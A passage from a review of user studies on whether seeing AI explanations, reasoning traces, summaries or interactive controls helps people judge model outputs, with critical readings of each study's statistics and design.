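People in the format experiment reported a problem in 92 to 96 percent of flawed versions, depending on the format. People in the moral experiment did so for 39 to 69 percent, depending on the kind of flaw. In the exam experiment, people who saw the trace rejected only 46 percent of wrong answers. Differences between the experiments could explain much of this variation.

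| Study | Participants | Task | Source of the errors | Answer-only group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues | About 125 high-school graduates | Exam problems | The model's own | Yes |
| Park and colleagues | 800 crowd workers | Moral verdicts | Planted | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 68 online participants | Yes-or-no facts | Planted | No |
| Lim and colleagues | 50 people from university classes | Arithmetic, facts and logic | Planted | No |

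Unlike ordinary users, participants in the format experiment saw the same problem in all six formats, some with an error and some without, so they could compare the versions to look for errors. The problems were also easy enough for many of them to solve. In the moral experiment, each person saw only one item and had nothing to compare it with.

Participants in both experiments were told to look for errors, so they probably caught more than they would in everyday use. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually wants the answer and has no particular reason to inspect the reasoning. In the student drop-out experiment described earlier, most people missed an instruction hidden in the explanation.

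Planted errors may also be easier to find than a model's own. When researchers alter one sentence in sound reasoning, it clashes with the rest. The rationale about Miami is an extreme case, since it puts the city in California and then on the Atlantic within two sentences. When a model makes a mistake on its own, it tends to build later steps on that mistake, so the reasoning can be consistent throughout. To catch the error, the reader has to know that the step is false, and the high-school graduates often didn't know enough physics or chemistry to do that.

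Those graduates may still have noticed signs of a wrong answer that don't take expertise to recognize. R1's traces include second thoughts, such as "But wait", and the model may produce more of them when a problem is hard for it. This could explain why people who couldn't solve a problem judged the answers somewhat better with the trace than without it. Palod and colleagues didn't examine which features of the traces people responded to.

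## Does it matter how much of the reasoning is shown?

A full reasoning trace can take minutes to read, while a summary takes seconds. In the exam experiment, people who saw the trace judged slightly more answers correctly than people who saw the summary, but the groups were too small to show which display is better. Other researchers have varied the length or detail of explanations in larger experiments.

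### The search for a middling amount

Before reasoning models existed, people argued that a medium amount of explanation works best, because too little leaves users guessing and too much overwhelms them.

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested this with a program that recommended songs. Seventeen people listened to the songs, read explanations on paper and said why they thought the program had chosen each song. The researchers varied how sound (truthful) and how complete the explanations were. One group received explanations that were high in both, another received explanations that were medium in both, and the other two received explanations that were high in only one.

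Most people who saw the medium version were among those who understood the program least, although the researchers had expected that version to do best. Three of the four best scores came from people with the fullest and most truthful explanations. The three people who trusted their explanations least had all seen a complete but oversimplified version, and one of them couldn't see why it kept mentioning only loudness. With four or five people in each group, these results are only hints. The scores measure how well people understood the program, not whether they could spot its bad recommendations.

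*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) provides better evidence for showing a medium amount. It reports an experiment with 103 people on an online course. Students graded each other's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient graders. One group read only that their grade came from their peers. A second group also read a short account of how the algorithm corrected for bias, and a third saw this account plus the original grades and the adjustments.

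Among students who got a lower grade than they had given themselves, average trust was 3.0 out of 6 with the least information, 3.7 with the medium amount and 2.8 with the most. Among students who got roughly the grade they expected, average trust was 4.2, 3.7 and 3.9, respectively. Averaged across both groups, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust.

Kizilcec concludes that designers should provide neither too little information nor too much. But the fullest version also added a different kind of information, the original grades. Kizilcec points out that seeing these may make a disappointed student think about the unfair ones again. A longer account of the algorithm might not have had that effect. The experiment also didn't test whether students trusted accurate grades more than inaccurate ones, so the extra trust may not have been appropriate.

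### Explanations that contain no information

People may respond to the presence of an explanation regardless of its content. In an experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the request was small, 60 percent agreed if the researcher gave no reason, and 94 percent agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush. When the researcher's reason was having to make copies, which added no information, 93 percent agreed.

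Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw "placebic" ones, which have the form of a reason but no content, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

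Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. On most questions about trust, the placebic and real explanations had the same median rating, which was higher than that of the group without explanations. But on the most direct statement, "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations", the median was 3 without explanations, 4 with placebic ones and 5 with real ones, so the content of the real explanations may have increased trust.

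This experiment was tiny, and chance alone would produce a difference as large as zero out of ten versus four out of ten about 9 percent of the time. There was also no right answer about the salad, so choosing it was not a mistake. The experiment's lasting contribution is Eiband and colleagues' recommendation to compare real explanations with both empty explanations and no explanation. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether people responded to the content or only to being given a reason.

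### Three levels of detail

Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, compared three levels of detail in explanations of a program that answers questions from a database. The program translates a plain-English question into SQL, a database query language, and runs the query. The participants were 97 undergraduates with no programming background. Each judged whether the program's answers to 30 questions were correct, and learned after each judgement whether it was right. The program had answered 17 of the questions correctly.

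At the low level, participants saw the program's confidence score for its query. The medium level also highlighted the words in the question that most influenced the query. The high level added a plain-English description of each step of the query, with further confidence scores and highlights. In the table, d′ (discrimination) is calculated from the group averages.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
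| Correct outputs accepted | 68.8% | 68.6% | 72.8% |
| Incorrect outputs accepted | 50.5% | 51.5% | 54.7% |
| Outputs judged correctly | 60.4% | 59.9% | 60.9% |
| d′ | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Average time per question | 17 seconds | 18 seconds | 36 seconds |

People who saw the most detail spent twice as long on each question and accepted somewhat more outputs, both correct and incorrect, but they were no better at telling the two apart. Someone who accepted every output would have been right 56.7 percent of the time, and all three groups did only slightly better than that.

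Rai and colleagues nevertheless favour the medium level, for two reasons. First, its users became more accurate over the session, while the other groups became less accurate. Since all three groups had about the same average, the medium group must have started worse than the others and finished better. Its users could have been learning, but the researchers only fitted trend lines and did not report whether chance could explain them.

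The second reason given for preferring the medium level is that trust fell in all three groups over the session, but least in the medium group. It isn't clear why a smaller fall is better, because the program was wrong on 13 of 30 questions while reporting confidence above 95 percent, so people had good reason to trust it less. Rai and colleagues suggest that participants lowered their trust because they realised they had been trusting the program too much.

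### Hiring with information the AI lacks

Users often know something that a model doesn't. For example, a manager who has interviewed a job applicant has information that isn't in the CV. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether reading a model's reasoning makes people less likely to use such knowledge.

The researchers asked 752 people to decide whether to hire a series of fictional applicants. Participants and the AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For the first 20 applicants, both saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which mattered more than either of the others. The AI never saw this rating, and the researchers told participants so.

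Participants decided on each applicant before and after seeing the AI's recommendation, and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision. They received no feedback on whether they were right. One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. A second group also saw brief reasoning with one argument, and a third saw extensive reasoning with three.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
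|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with AI, without personality ratings | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with AI, with personality ratings | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from personality ratings | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Once they had the extra information, all three groups agreed with the AI less often and made much more accurate decisions. But people who saw reasoning still followed the AI on roughly one more applicant in 20 than people who didn't, and they gained less accuracy from the personality ratings. Both differences were statistically significant. The length of the reasoning didn't detectably change how often people agreed with the AI.

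The paper describes this agreement as trust, but it measures reliance and doesn't separate correct recommendations from incorrect ones. The extra agreement may still have been harmful once people had the personality ratings. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right. Chen and colleagues designed the task so that people with all three ratings would be more accurate than the AI, so they should be right in most of their disagreements with it. Deferring to the AI more often would then lower their accuracy unless they did so mostly when it was right.

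However, the smaller gain in accuracy overstates this harm, because the gain also depends on how accurate people were before they had the personality ratings. For example, if people without reasoning improved from 60 to 78 percent and people with reasoning improved from 62 to 78 percent, the second group would gain two points less despite ending up just as accurate. Chen and colleagues write that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when the AI was the better judge. The smaller gain therefore probably reflects both a benefit in the first phase and a harm in the second.

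Neither group saw the AI's raw reasoning. The researchers had a model rewrite it, telling the model to give reasons supporting the final decision in the extensive version and to avoid conclusions such as "difficult to decide" in the brief one. The rewritten text was meant to read as if the AI were working the problem out at that moment. These texts are more like the one-sided arguments in the exam experiment than like raw reasoning. Chen and colleagues had suggested that signs of doubt in a model's reasoning might help people judge it, but the rewriting removed many of those signs.

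### Logic problems with summaries and full traces

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries with full traces. With help from an AI chatbot, 559 people worked on ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The researchers picked problems on which the AI was right only half the time. Afterwards, participants estimated how many problems they had solved and answered questionnaires about the chatbot.

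| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-5 | gpt-oss-20b |
| When the answer appeared | At once | With the summary | After the user pressed a button |
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The comparison between the summary and the answer alone is more reliable because both groups used the same model. Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points but didn't improve performance. Given the size of the groups, a summary could plausibly have lowered the average score by 0.4 problems or raised it by 0.2. The added trust was unwarranted because the model was no more accurate with a summary than without one.

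People who saw full traces solved about 0.7 fewer problems than people who saw only the answer. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, because the full-trace group differed in two other ways. The researchers used the open-weight gpt-oss-20b for this group because GPT-5's full trace isn't available, and they hid the answer behind a button so that people would read the trace first.

Fernandes and colleagues tried to make the models comparable by choosing problems on which both scored five out of ten. But models with the same score can still differ in how clearly they write or how convincing they are when wrong. Participants could also send the chatbot as many messages as they liked, and GPT-5 may have answered their follow-up questions better. The unlimited messaging also means the displays were not strictly display-only.

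The researchers argue that the button should have helped people by giving them a chance to think before they saw the answer, so the real harm of full traces may be larger than the results suggest. That is possible, but the button may also have led some people to guess the model's answer from a confusing trace. Researchers would have to show a trace and a summary from the same model in the same way to separate these explanations, as in the exam experiment but with larger groups.

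Participants' descriptions of how they used the chatbot suggest that many people don't use a reasoning trace to check the answer. In the group shown the full trace, 35 percent mainly took their answers from the AI, and only 21 percent worked out their own answer and compared it with the AI's reasoning. In the group shown summaries, 28 percent mainly took the AI's answers and 29 percent compared its reasoning with their own answer. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the text a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

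In both the hiring and logic experiments, whether reasoning was shown had a clearer effect than how much was shown. Brief and extensive reasoning raised agreement by similar amounts, and summaries and full traces raised trust by similar amounts. These results are consistent with people responding mostly to being given a reason. But neither experiment included the kind of empty explanation that Eiband and colleagues recommend, so the content may have mattered too.

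### Does easy reading make people overconfident?

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the overestimates come from processing fluency, the ease with which people take in information. Someone who easily follows a well-written argument may feel that she understands the problem, and may then treat this feeling as evidence that her answer is right, although the AI did the reasoning. One participant in the full-trace group wrote that the model "guided me step by step" and made them more confident of choosing correctly.

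As evidence, the researchers point to ratings of how interesting and exciting the chatbot was, which both displays raised by about 0.6 points on a scale from −3 to 3. People who gave higher ratings tended to overestimate their scores more. Trust also predicted overestimation, but not detectably once the researchers accounted for the ratings of interest.

This evidence is weak. The ratings measured interest, not ease of reading. Participants also gave them after finishing the problems, so believing they had done well may have made them like the chatbot more. The main difficulty is that seeing the reasoning didn't detectably raise people's estimates of their own scores. All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems, and the full-trace group overestimated most because it solved fewer.

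People who saw only answers still overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems, so most of the overconfidence was present without any reasoning to read. If easy reading were the cause, summaries should produce more overconfidence than long traces that some people found confusing. They produced slightly less, though chance could explain the difference. To test this explanation properly, researchers would have to vary how easily a text reads while keeping its length and content the same, as Fernandes and colleagues propose in part.

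In the experiment, seeing the AI's reasoning did not make participants better at judging whether their own answers were right. After each problem, they rated their confidence in their answer from 0 to 100. In every group, they were only slightly more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The gap was 6.5 points for those who saw only the AI's answer, 6.2 points with a summary of its reasoning and 4.7 points with a full trace. The differences between groups were not significant.

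### What the explanation leaves out

Two explanations of the same length can affect trust very differently if they leave out different things. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) showed this with a model that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. The researchers first asked law students which facts such a model should and shouldn't use. The students most often objected to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail terms and missed court dates.

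The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring past jail terms and missed court dates. They showed 41 of the students either the model's complete rules or one of three explanations, also written as rules, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender | Past jail terms and missed court dates | Would trust the model |
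|---|---|---|---|
| The complete model | Included | Absent | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Second explanation | Absent | Absent | 70% |
| Third explanation | Absent | Included | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but the differences are far too large to attribute to chance. Seeing the complete model rather than an explanation of it made almost no difference as long as race and gender appeared. When they did not appear, most students trusted a model that they would otherwise have rejected. The students' written reasons also mostly concerned race and gender.

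The model predicted outcomes correctly 83 percent of the time, whichever explanation students saw. The students wanted it to be fair as well as accurate, so their trust concerned a different "contract", in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, from the one in most of the experiments above. Testing accuracy alone would not have shown that the explanations had misled them.

All three explanations gave the same prediction as the model in at least 97 percent of cases. This is possible because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Suppose every defendant over 40 owned a house and no younger defendant did. A model that used only age would then make the same predictions as an explanation that mentioned only house ownership. The explanation would be wrong about what the model used even though every prediction matched, so matching a model's outputs is a poor test of faithfulness.

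The third explanation was unsound as well as incomplete, because it named past jail terms and missed court dates, which the model ignored. The second explanation didn't include these reassuring details, but 70 percent of the students who saw it still trusted the model. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations described correlations, not causes, but students were still misled.

Lakkaraju and Bastani set out to mislead people, but an explanation can also omit something important unintentionally. In the hiring experiment, two of the ten past applicants had identical ratings for education and experience, yet only one got the job. This suggested that something else had influenced the decisions, and that the AI's recommendations, which were based on those two ratings, might be unreliable. In Chen and colleagues' example of the reasoning, the AI rejects an applicant because the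 company had turned down someone with the same experience and a better education. Neither the brief nor the extensive version mentions the two identical applicants. A reader would have had to find them in the record of past decisions, and people who read a moral argument with a missing step usually didn't notice the gap. The extensive version was almost three times as long as the brief one, but the extra text only gave more reasons to reject the applicant.

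## What changes when users can test, correct or steer the model?

Users can't tell what an explanation leaves out by rereading it. In the bail experiment, most students who read explanations that omitted race and gender trusted a model they would otherwise have rejected. If they could have changed a defendant's race and submitted the case again, some might have seen the prediction change. Controls can therefore give users evidence that a static explanation doesn't. But most experiments on controls have measured how well people understand a model or how they feel about it, and few have measured whether people get better at catching its mistakes.

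### Probing an admissions algorithm

In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested probing with 199 people recruited online. Participants studied an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept. It weighted 15 attributes of each applicant and added up the results.

Some participants could change an applicant's attributes and watch the decision update, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. Half of each group also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed to the decision. A control group saw only a list of the attributes.

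Participants then answered 12 questions about the algorithm, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Three questions concerned attributes whose names the researchers had hidden, so that participants couldn't answer from common sense, for example by guessing that better grades help. The averages below are calculated from the paper's regression results.

| What participants had | Right answers, out of 12 | Minutes spent | Trust, out of 7 |
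|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed applicants and workings | 6.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable applicants | 6.9 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable applicants and workings | 7.5 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

Cheng and colleagues report that adjustable inputs added about two correct answers and almost five minutes, while showing the workings added about one correct answer. Their regression appears to have combined the control group with the group that saw only fixed applicants, which makes these effects look larger. Across the four interfaces alone, adjustable inputs added 1.6 correct answers and 4.3 minutes, and showing the workings added 0.7 correct answers.

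Probing has a clear advantage over browsing because it lets users change one attribute at a time. Two applicants in a fixed set usually differ in several attributes, so a user can't tell which attribute led to the different decisions. A user who changes only the maths score and sees a weak reject become a weak accept knows that the maths score changed the decision.

But people with adjustable inputs could also create as many examples as they liked, and they spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with about 7 for people who browsed a fixed set of applicants. More time with a larger fixed set might have taught people just as much. Participants also seem to have had the interface in front of them during the quiz. If so, people with adjustable inputs could sometimes have entered the change described in a question and read off the answer, without learning how the algorithm worked.

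People with adjustable inputs also felt they understood the algorithm better, by about half a point out of seven. Showing the workings improved scores but didn't make people feel they understood better. Neither feature detectably changed trust. Some participants objected to any algorithm deciding on admissions, which better understanding doesn't address. One was "uneasy about the idea of a machine making the final decision".

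The quiz didn't test whether people could recognise a bad admissions decision. The apartment experiments showed that this is a separate skill. People who saw the price formula were the best at predicting the model's prices but sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes.

### Probing before a risky decision

Abbaspour Onari, Baer and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Trust in XAI*, measured what people did after probing a model. They asked 360 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about mushrooms, to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous with help from a model that was right about 80 percent of the time. Participants practised on five mushrooms, seeing the model's estimated probability for each and a chart of how much each feature contributed to it. Half could change the features and watch the probability and chart update, while the other half saw a fixed chart.

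Participants then saw 20 new mushrooms without a chart or prediction. They could classify each one themselves or hand the decision to the model. A right answer earned them 15 points, and a wrong one lost them either 10 or 25, depending on their group. The share of decisions they handed over is a strict measure of reliance because they had to choose whether to delegate before seeing the model's answer.

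Practising with the adjustable chart did not significantly change people's satisfaction with the explanations, their trust in the model or the share of decisions they handed over to it. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues write that the practice reduced the number of wrong decisions, but they report no statistical test of this.

Overall, participants relied on the model too little. They handed 35 percent of decisions to it and got 45 percent of the rest wrong. About 64 percent of all decisions were right, compared with the 80 percent they would have achieved by handing over every one. With the larger penalty, they lost about 3 points on average for each decision they made themselves and gained about 7 for each one they handed over.

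They were also poor at choosing which decisions to hand over to the model. It was wrong on 19.7 percent of the mushrooms they gave it, almost the same as its 20 percent error rate on all the mushrooms in the test.

This test made it hard for probing to help, because participants practiced on only five mushrooms and couldn't probe the model on the one they were deciding about. Probing might help more when users can do it on the case they are deciding.

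*Visible Reasoning* (Anbalagan, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon Web Services prototype that ranks the sources behind a language model's answer and lets the user exclude one and run the system again. In the paper's example, the system advises a fictional mathematics graduate to become a policy analyst. When the user excludes the graduate's social media profile, the advice changes to data scientist. The user can then decide whether social media posts are a good basis for career advice. But they would need to run the system several times with and without the profile to be sure that it made the difference, because a language model may change its answer between identical runs.

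Of the 50 people who tried the prototype, 92 percent rated the ranked evidence as helpful. They were rating the display, not the ability to exclude a source. Helpfulness ratings are also a poor guide to whether people can spot bad advice. When people in the exam experiment called a reasoning trace helpful, the answer was wrong 45 percent of the time.

### Feedback and the promise of improvement

Giving feedback may change how people feel about a model even if the model stays the same. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, isolated this effect in two experiments with 180 people each. Participants reviewed how a classifier had sorted 20 emails into hockey and baseball. In one experiment the classifier had learned from 16 emails and was about 76 percent accurate, and in the other it had learned from 200 and was about 94 percent accurate.

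Half the participants saw highlights on the three words that had most influenced each verdict. The researchers also varied the feedback people could give. Some could give none, some confirmed or corrected each verdict, and some told the classifier which three words it should have used. The researchers said the classifier would learn from this feedback after the 20 emails, but participants never saw its later verdicts. Any effect of feedback on their trust therefore came from giving it or expecting it to work, not from seeing the classifier improve.

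The table shows the share of people who agreed that they would trust the classifier to sort emails. Each group had about 30 people.

| What participants had | 76% accurate | 94% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 57% | 90% |
| Highlights | 30% | 73% |
| Highlights, could correct verdicts | 38% | 77% |
| Highlights, could suggest words | 45% | 83% |
| Could correct verdicts | 73% | 70% |
| Could suggest words | 77% | 63% |

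With the less accurate classifier, highlights lowered trust and feedback raised it. Highlights also frustrated people more because they showed how poor the classifier's reasons were. Among people who saw highlights but could not give feedback, 73 percent expected to find the classifier frustrating, compared with 23 percent of those who could suggest words but saw no highlights.

With the more accurate classifier, only one pair of groups differed significantly in trust. People who suggested words without seeing highlights trusted the classifier less than people who saw only its verdicts. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people dislike giving detailed feedback when they can't see why the model needs it.

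These results look worse when we compare the two classifiers. People who saw only verdicts were 33 points more likely to trust the better classifier than the worse one. Among people who gave feedback without seeing highlights, that gap disappeared or reversed. The researchers ran the experiments separately and didn't test this comparison, but chance would not easily produce such a large change with groups of 30. When people saw highlights, the gap was about 40 points whether or not they could give feedback. Feedback without an explanation may therefore make people's trust depend less on how good the classifier is.

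Some of the added trust in the worse classifier was reasonable because the classifier could improve. When the researchers later trained it on each person's feedback, its average accuracy rose from 76.5 percent to 83.6 percent with corrected verdicts and to 86.2 percent with suggested words. The better classifier gained at most 1.4 percentage points. Feedback from people who saw highlights was no more useful to either classifier than feedback from people who didn't.

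Many people expected the classifier to improve even though they had given it no feedback. In the experiment with the worse classifier, 53 percent of those who couldn't give feedback thought it would now correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong. Some believed that such programs improve just by running. People who reject a chatbot's answer may likewise assume they have taught it something.

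When user feedback improves a model, researchers can mistakenly conclude that users have become better at judging its outputs. Suppose users in a yes-or-no task accept 80 percent of right outputs and 60 percent of wrong ones. If their feedback raises the model's accuracy from 76.5 to 86.2 percent and they keep accepting outputs at the same rates, the users' own accuracy rises from 70.6 to 74.5 percent, even though their judgment has not improved. Researchers could check for this by giving the improved model to people who had no part in correcting it.

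### When correcting a model lowers trust

In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan let people see how a program performed after they had corrected it. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 photographs, with boxes around the faces that the program had supposedly detected. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves and put errors in 18 of the 90 photographs. Accuracy rose from 70 to 90 percent over the three rounds for some participants, fell from 90 to 70 percent for others, and stayed at 80 percent for the rest.

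About half the participants had to fix every error by deleting or drawing boxes. The researchers told them the program would learn from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it "updated". The other participants only said whether each photograph was right or wrong, and nobody suggested that the program would learn from this.

People who corrected the program's errors trusted it less, and thought it was less accurate, than people who only marked them. The researchers had expected the effect to depend on whether the program seemed to respond, but they found no sign of this. They attribute the effect to people remembering errors better when they fix them, because fixing an error takes more effort than marking it. Lower trust isn't necessarily bad, since the people who only marked errors may have trusted the program too much.

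Users' sense of control also had little to do with how much control they had. People who saw accuracy rise were more likely than those who saw it stay the same to agree that the program had used their corrections properly, although it had used none of them.

In the email experiment, by contrast, feedback raised trust in the less accurate classifier. Two differences might explain this. Suggesting a few words or correcting a label takes less work than redrawing boxes. The email participants also rated the classifier before they could see the promised improvement, whereas people in the face experiment had seen the program keep making mistakes. Even the improving version got three of the last 30 photographs wrong.

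People may also use a model more without trusting it more. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), cited by Honeycutt and colleagues, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Someone who can fix a bad forecast risks less by using an algorithm she considers mediocre. But she may also make good forecasts worse, so greater use doesn't guarantee better decisions.

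### Editing a language model's reasoning

Steering a language model means changing or adding to its reasoning and having the model continue from the new text. Changing the text on the screen has no effect unless the software also sends the change to the model. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought* (Conklin and North, 2026) warns that a deleted claim may also remain in an earlier answer or summary that the model still reads. According to the paper, DeepSeek's API ignores reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer's request includes tools, such as a search function. Editing that reasoning would therefore change nothing in a request without tools.

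In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) present Hippo, a program that turns DeepSeek R1's reasoning trace into a tree of topics. Users can add, edit, delete or regenerate parts of the tree. Hippo also pauses so users can supply information the model can't get on its own, such as their budget. R1 then generates its answer from the edited reasoning.

Sixteen people used Hippo and a plainer program to think through everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who eats their food without asking. Users could edit the reasoning in both programs, but the plainer one showed it as ordinary text. The experiment therefore compared two ways of editing, and doesn't show what editing adds to an explanation that users can only read.

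Participants rated both programs on seven-point scales. They gave Hippo higher scores for control over the reasoning (5.8 vs. 4.2), awareness of the model's assumptions (6.3 vs. 4.7) and confidence in their own decision (6.1 vs. 5.1). Ratings for satisfaction with the answer and caution in reading it didn't differ significantly. Seven people said Hippo made them more cautious about the final answer, and seven said it made them less cautious.

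Pang and colleagues write that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous reasoning, but they didn't measure whether anyone caught a mistake, and the dilemmas in the study had no right answers. Participants reported feeling more in control and more confident, which could be harmful if the advice was bad.

A sense of ownership may explain some of this confidence. One participant trusted the final response "to align with my feedback". Users are likely to think an answer is right if it builds on what they just told the model, even when they are mistaken. The answers may also have been better because people gave the model more information. One participant told Hippo that the friend tended to gaslight people, and the answer included advice on how to respond. Putting the same fact in the original question might have worked just as well.

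Participants rarely changed the reasoning unless Hippo displayed a question for them. With the plainer program, only four of the 16 typed in their own experiences or opinions. In the experiments with editable concepts, about a third of people never used the control.

### Steering towards the right answer

*Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) compared steering a model's reasoning with reading a trace that users couldn't edit, on problems that mostly had definite answers. Its program draws the reasoning of Llama 2, an older open-weight model, as a graph. Users can delete a step and everything that follows from it, or add their own step and have the model continue from there.

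Twenty-four students took part. On school maths problems, 91.7 percent of final answers were right with the controls, compared with 74.8 percent with the fixed trace. On planning tasks such as scheduling a conference, the figures were 92 and 68 percent. Average trust was 4.6 out of 5 with the controls and 2.8 with the fixed trace. Pather and colleagues do not report group sizes or significance tests, so these figures are hard to rely on.

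The comparison also favoured the controls, because people who saw the fixed trace could only accept the model's answer or have it start again. In the paper's example, the model has to count the legs on a farm with 9 cows and 31 chickens. It correctly gets 98, then adds two for the farmer. A user with the controls deletes the steps about the farmer and is left with 98. Someone reading the fixed trace could notice the same mistake and work out 98, but couldn't enter it. Some of the gain may therefore have come from letting people answer the question rather than from letting them steer the model.

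The accuracy figures also combine the wrong answers that users fixed with the right answers they spoiled. If the model initially gets 74.8 percent of the maths problems right, users could raise this to 91.7 percent by fixing two-thirds of its wrong answers and spoiling none of its right ones, or by fixing 82 percent of the wrong answers and spoiling 5 percent of the right ones. Pather and colleagues acknowledge that users may steer a model towards a wrong answer they already believe. Reporting the two rates separately would show how often this happens.

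### Controls that change only the display

Programs that let users steer a model usually present its reasoning in a new layout, which may help people by itself. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested layouts with 125 undergraduates. Each student judged ten solutions to school maths problems and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong.

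One group read plain text. The others saw the reasoning as highlighted text, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph. These three formats also had a summary of the problem, colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving through the steps. The researchers call them interactive, but they were display-only because users couldn't change the problem or the reasoning.

| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step located | Seconds per solution |
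|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have been right 90 percent of the time, which is better than any group did. The new formats may therefore have raised scores partly by making students more suspicious. But they also seem to have helped students find mistakes. Students got better at locating errors, and suspicion is less likely to explain that, since the solutions had four to seven steps and a guess would usually miss.

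Zhou and colleagues also conclude that the formats promote more appropriate reliance. To show this, they would need to know how often students rejected correct solutions, but each student saw only one correct solution. The paper also gives the same overall test result for accuracy, error location and time, so at least two of these results are probably mistakes. The separate comparisons with plain text, which have their own statistics, favour all three new formats for accuracy and error location but not for speed.

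Pather and colleagues attribute the improvement to steering, but their program also showed the reasoning as a graph, while people in the comparison group saw an ordinary trace. The graph could account for part of the improvement if it helps people find errors.

In a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, cited by Conklin and North, highlighting facts in the reasoning helped people recognise correct answers but could also make incorrect answers more persuasive.

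### Isolating the effect of control

Researchers could separate the effect of control from the effects of time and information by pairing participants. One would probe the model or edit its reasoning freely, and the other would watch a replay of the same changes and their results for the same length of time. Both would then judge the same right and wrong outputs from the same version of the model. If the participant with the controls judged the outputs more accurately, choosing the changes must have helped. If that participant only trusted the outputs more, including the wrong ones, a sense of ownership would be a likely reason.

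Conklin and North are running a trial that would answer part of this question and have not yet published results. Participants will use ordinary chat, chat that shows the raw reasoning, or a workspace that links each answer to the reasoning behind it. The conversations will match across the three conditions and include both correct and incorrect advice. The researchers plan to report overall accuracy, how often people accept incorrect advice, and how often they reject correct advice.

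Conklin and North's current prototype lets people view and navigate the reasoning, but edits that change the model's later answers are still only a proposal. To test such edits, they want to compare their workspace with a simpler program that also lets people edit the reasoning, using the same model and the same amount of generated text. Participants would have to correct an early assumption that the model had reused in later answers. The researchers would then check which affected conclusions people found and whether the deleted assumption came back. They write that if a large enough trial showed negligible benefit, that would count against their design even if users preferred it.

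## Can reasoning that users cannot test justify their trust?

Most users can read a model's reasoning but have no controls for testing it. Reading it often makes them more willing to accept an answer, but it may not give them a good reason to. One plausible argument is that displayed reasoning justifies trust only if it meets three conditions. It must faithfully reflect what determined the answer. It must differ between right and wrong answers, or it can't help users tell them apart. Users must also be able to check it, or they are taking the model's word for it. Few explanations without controls meet all three, but some kinds of trust don't require all three.

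### Which conditions are necessary?

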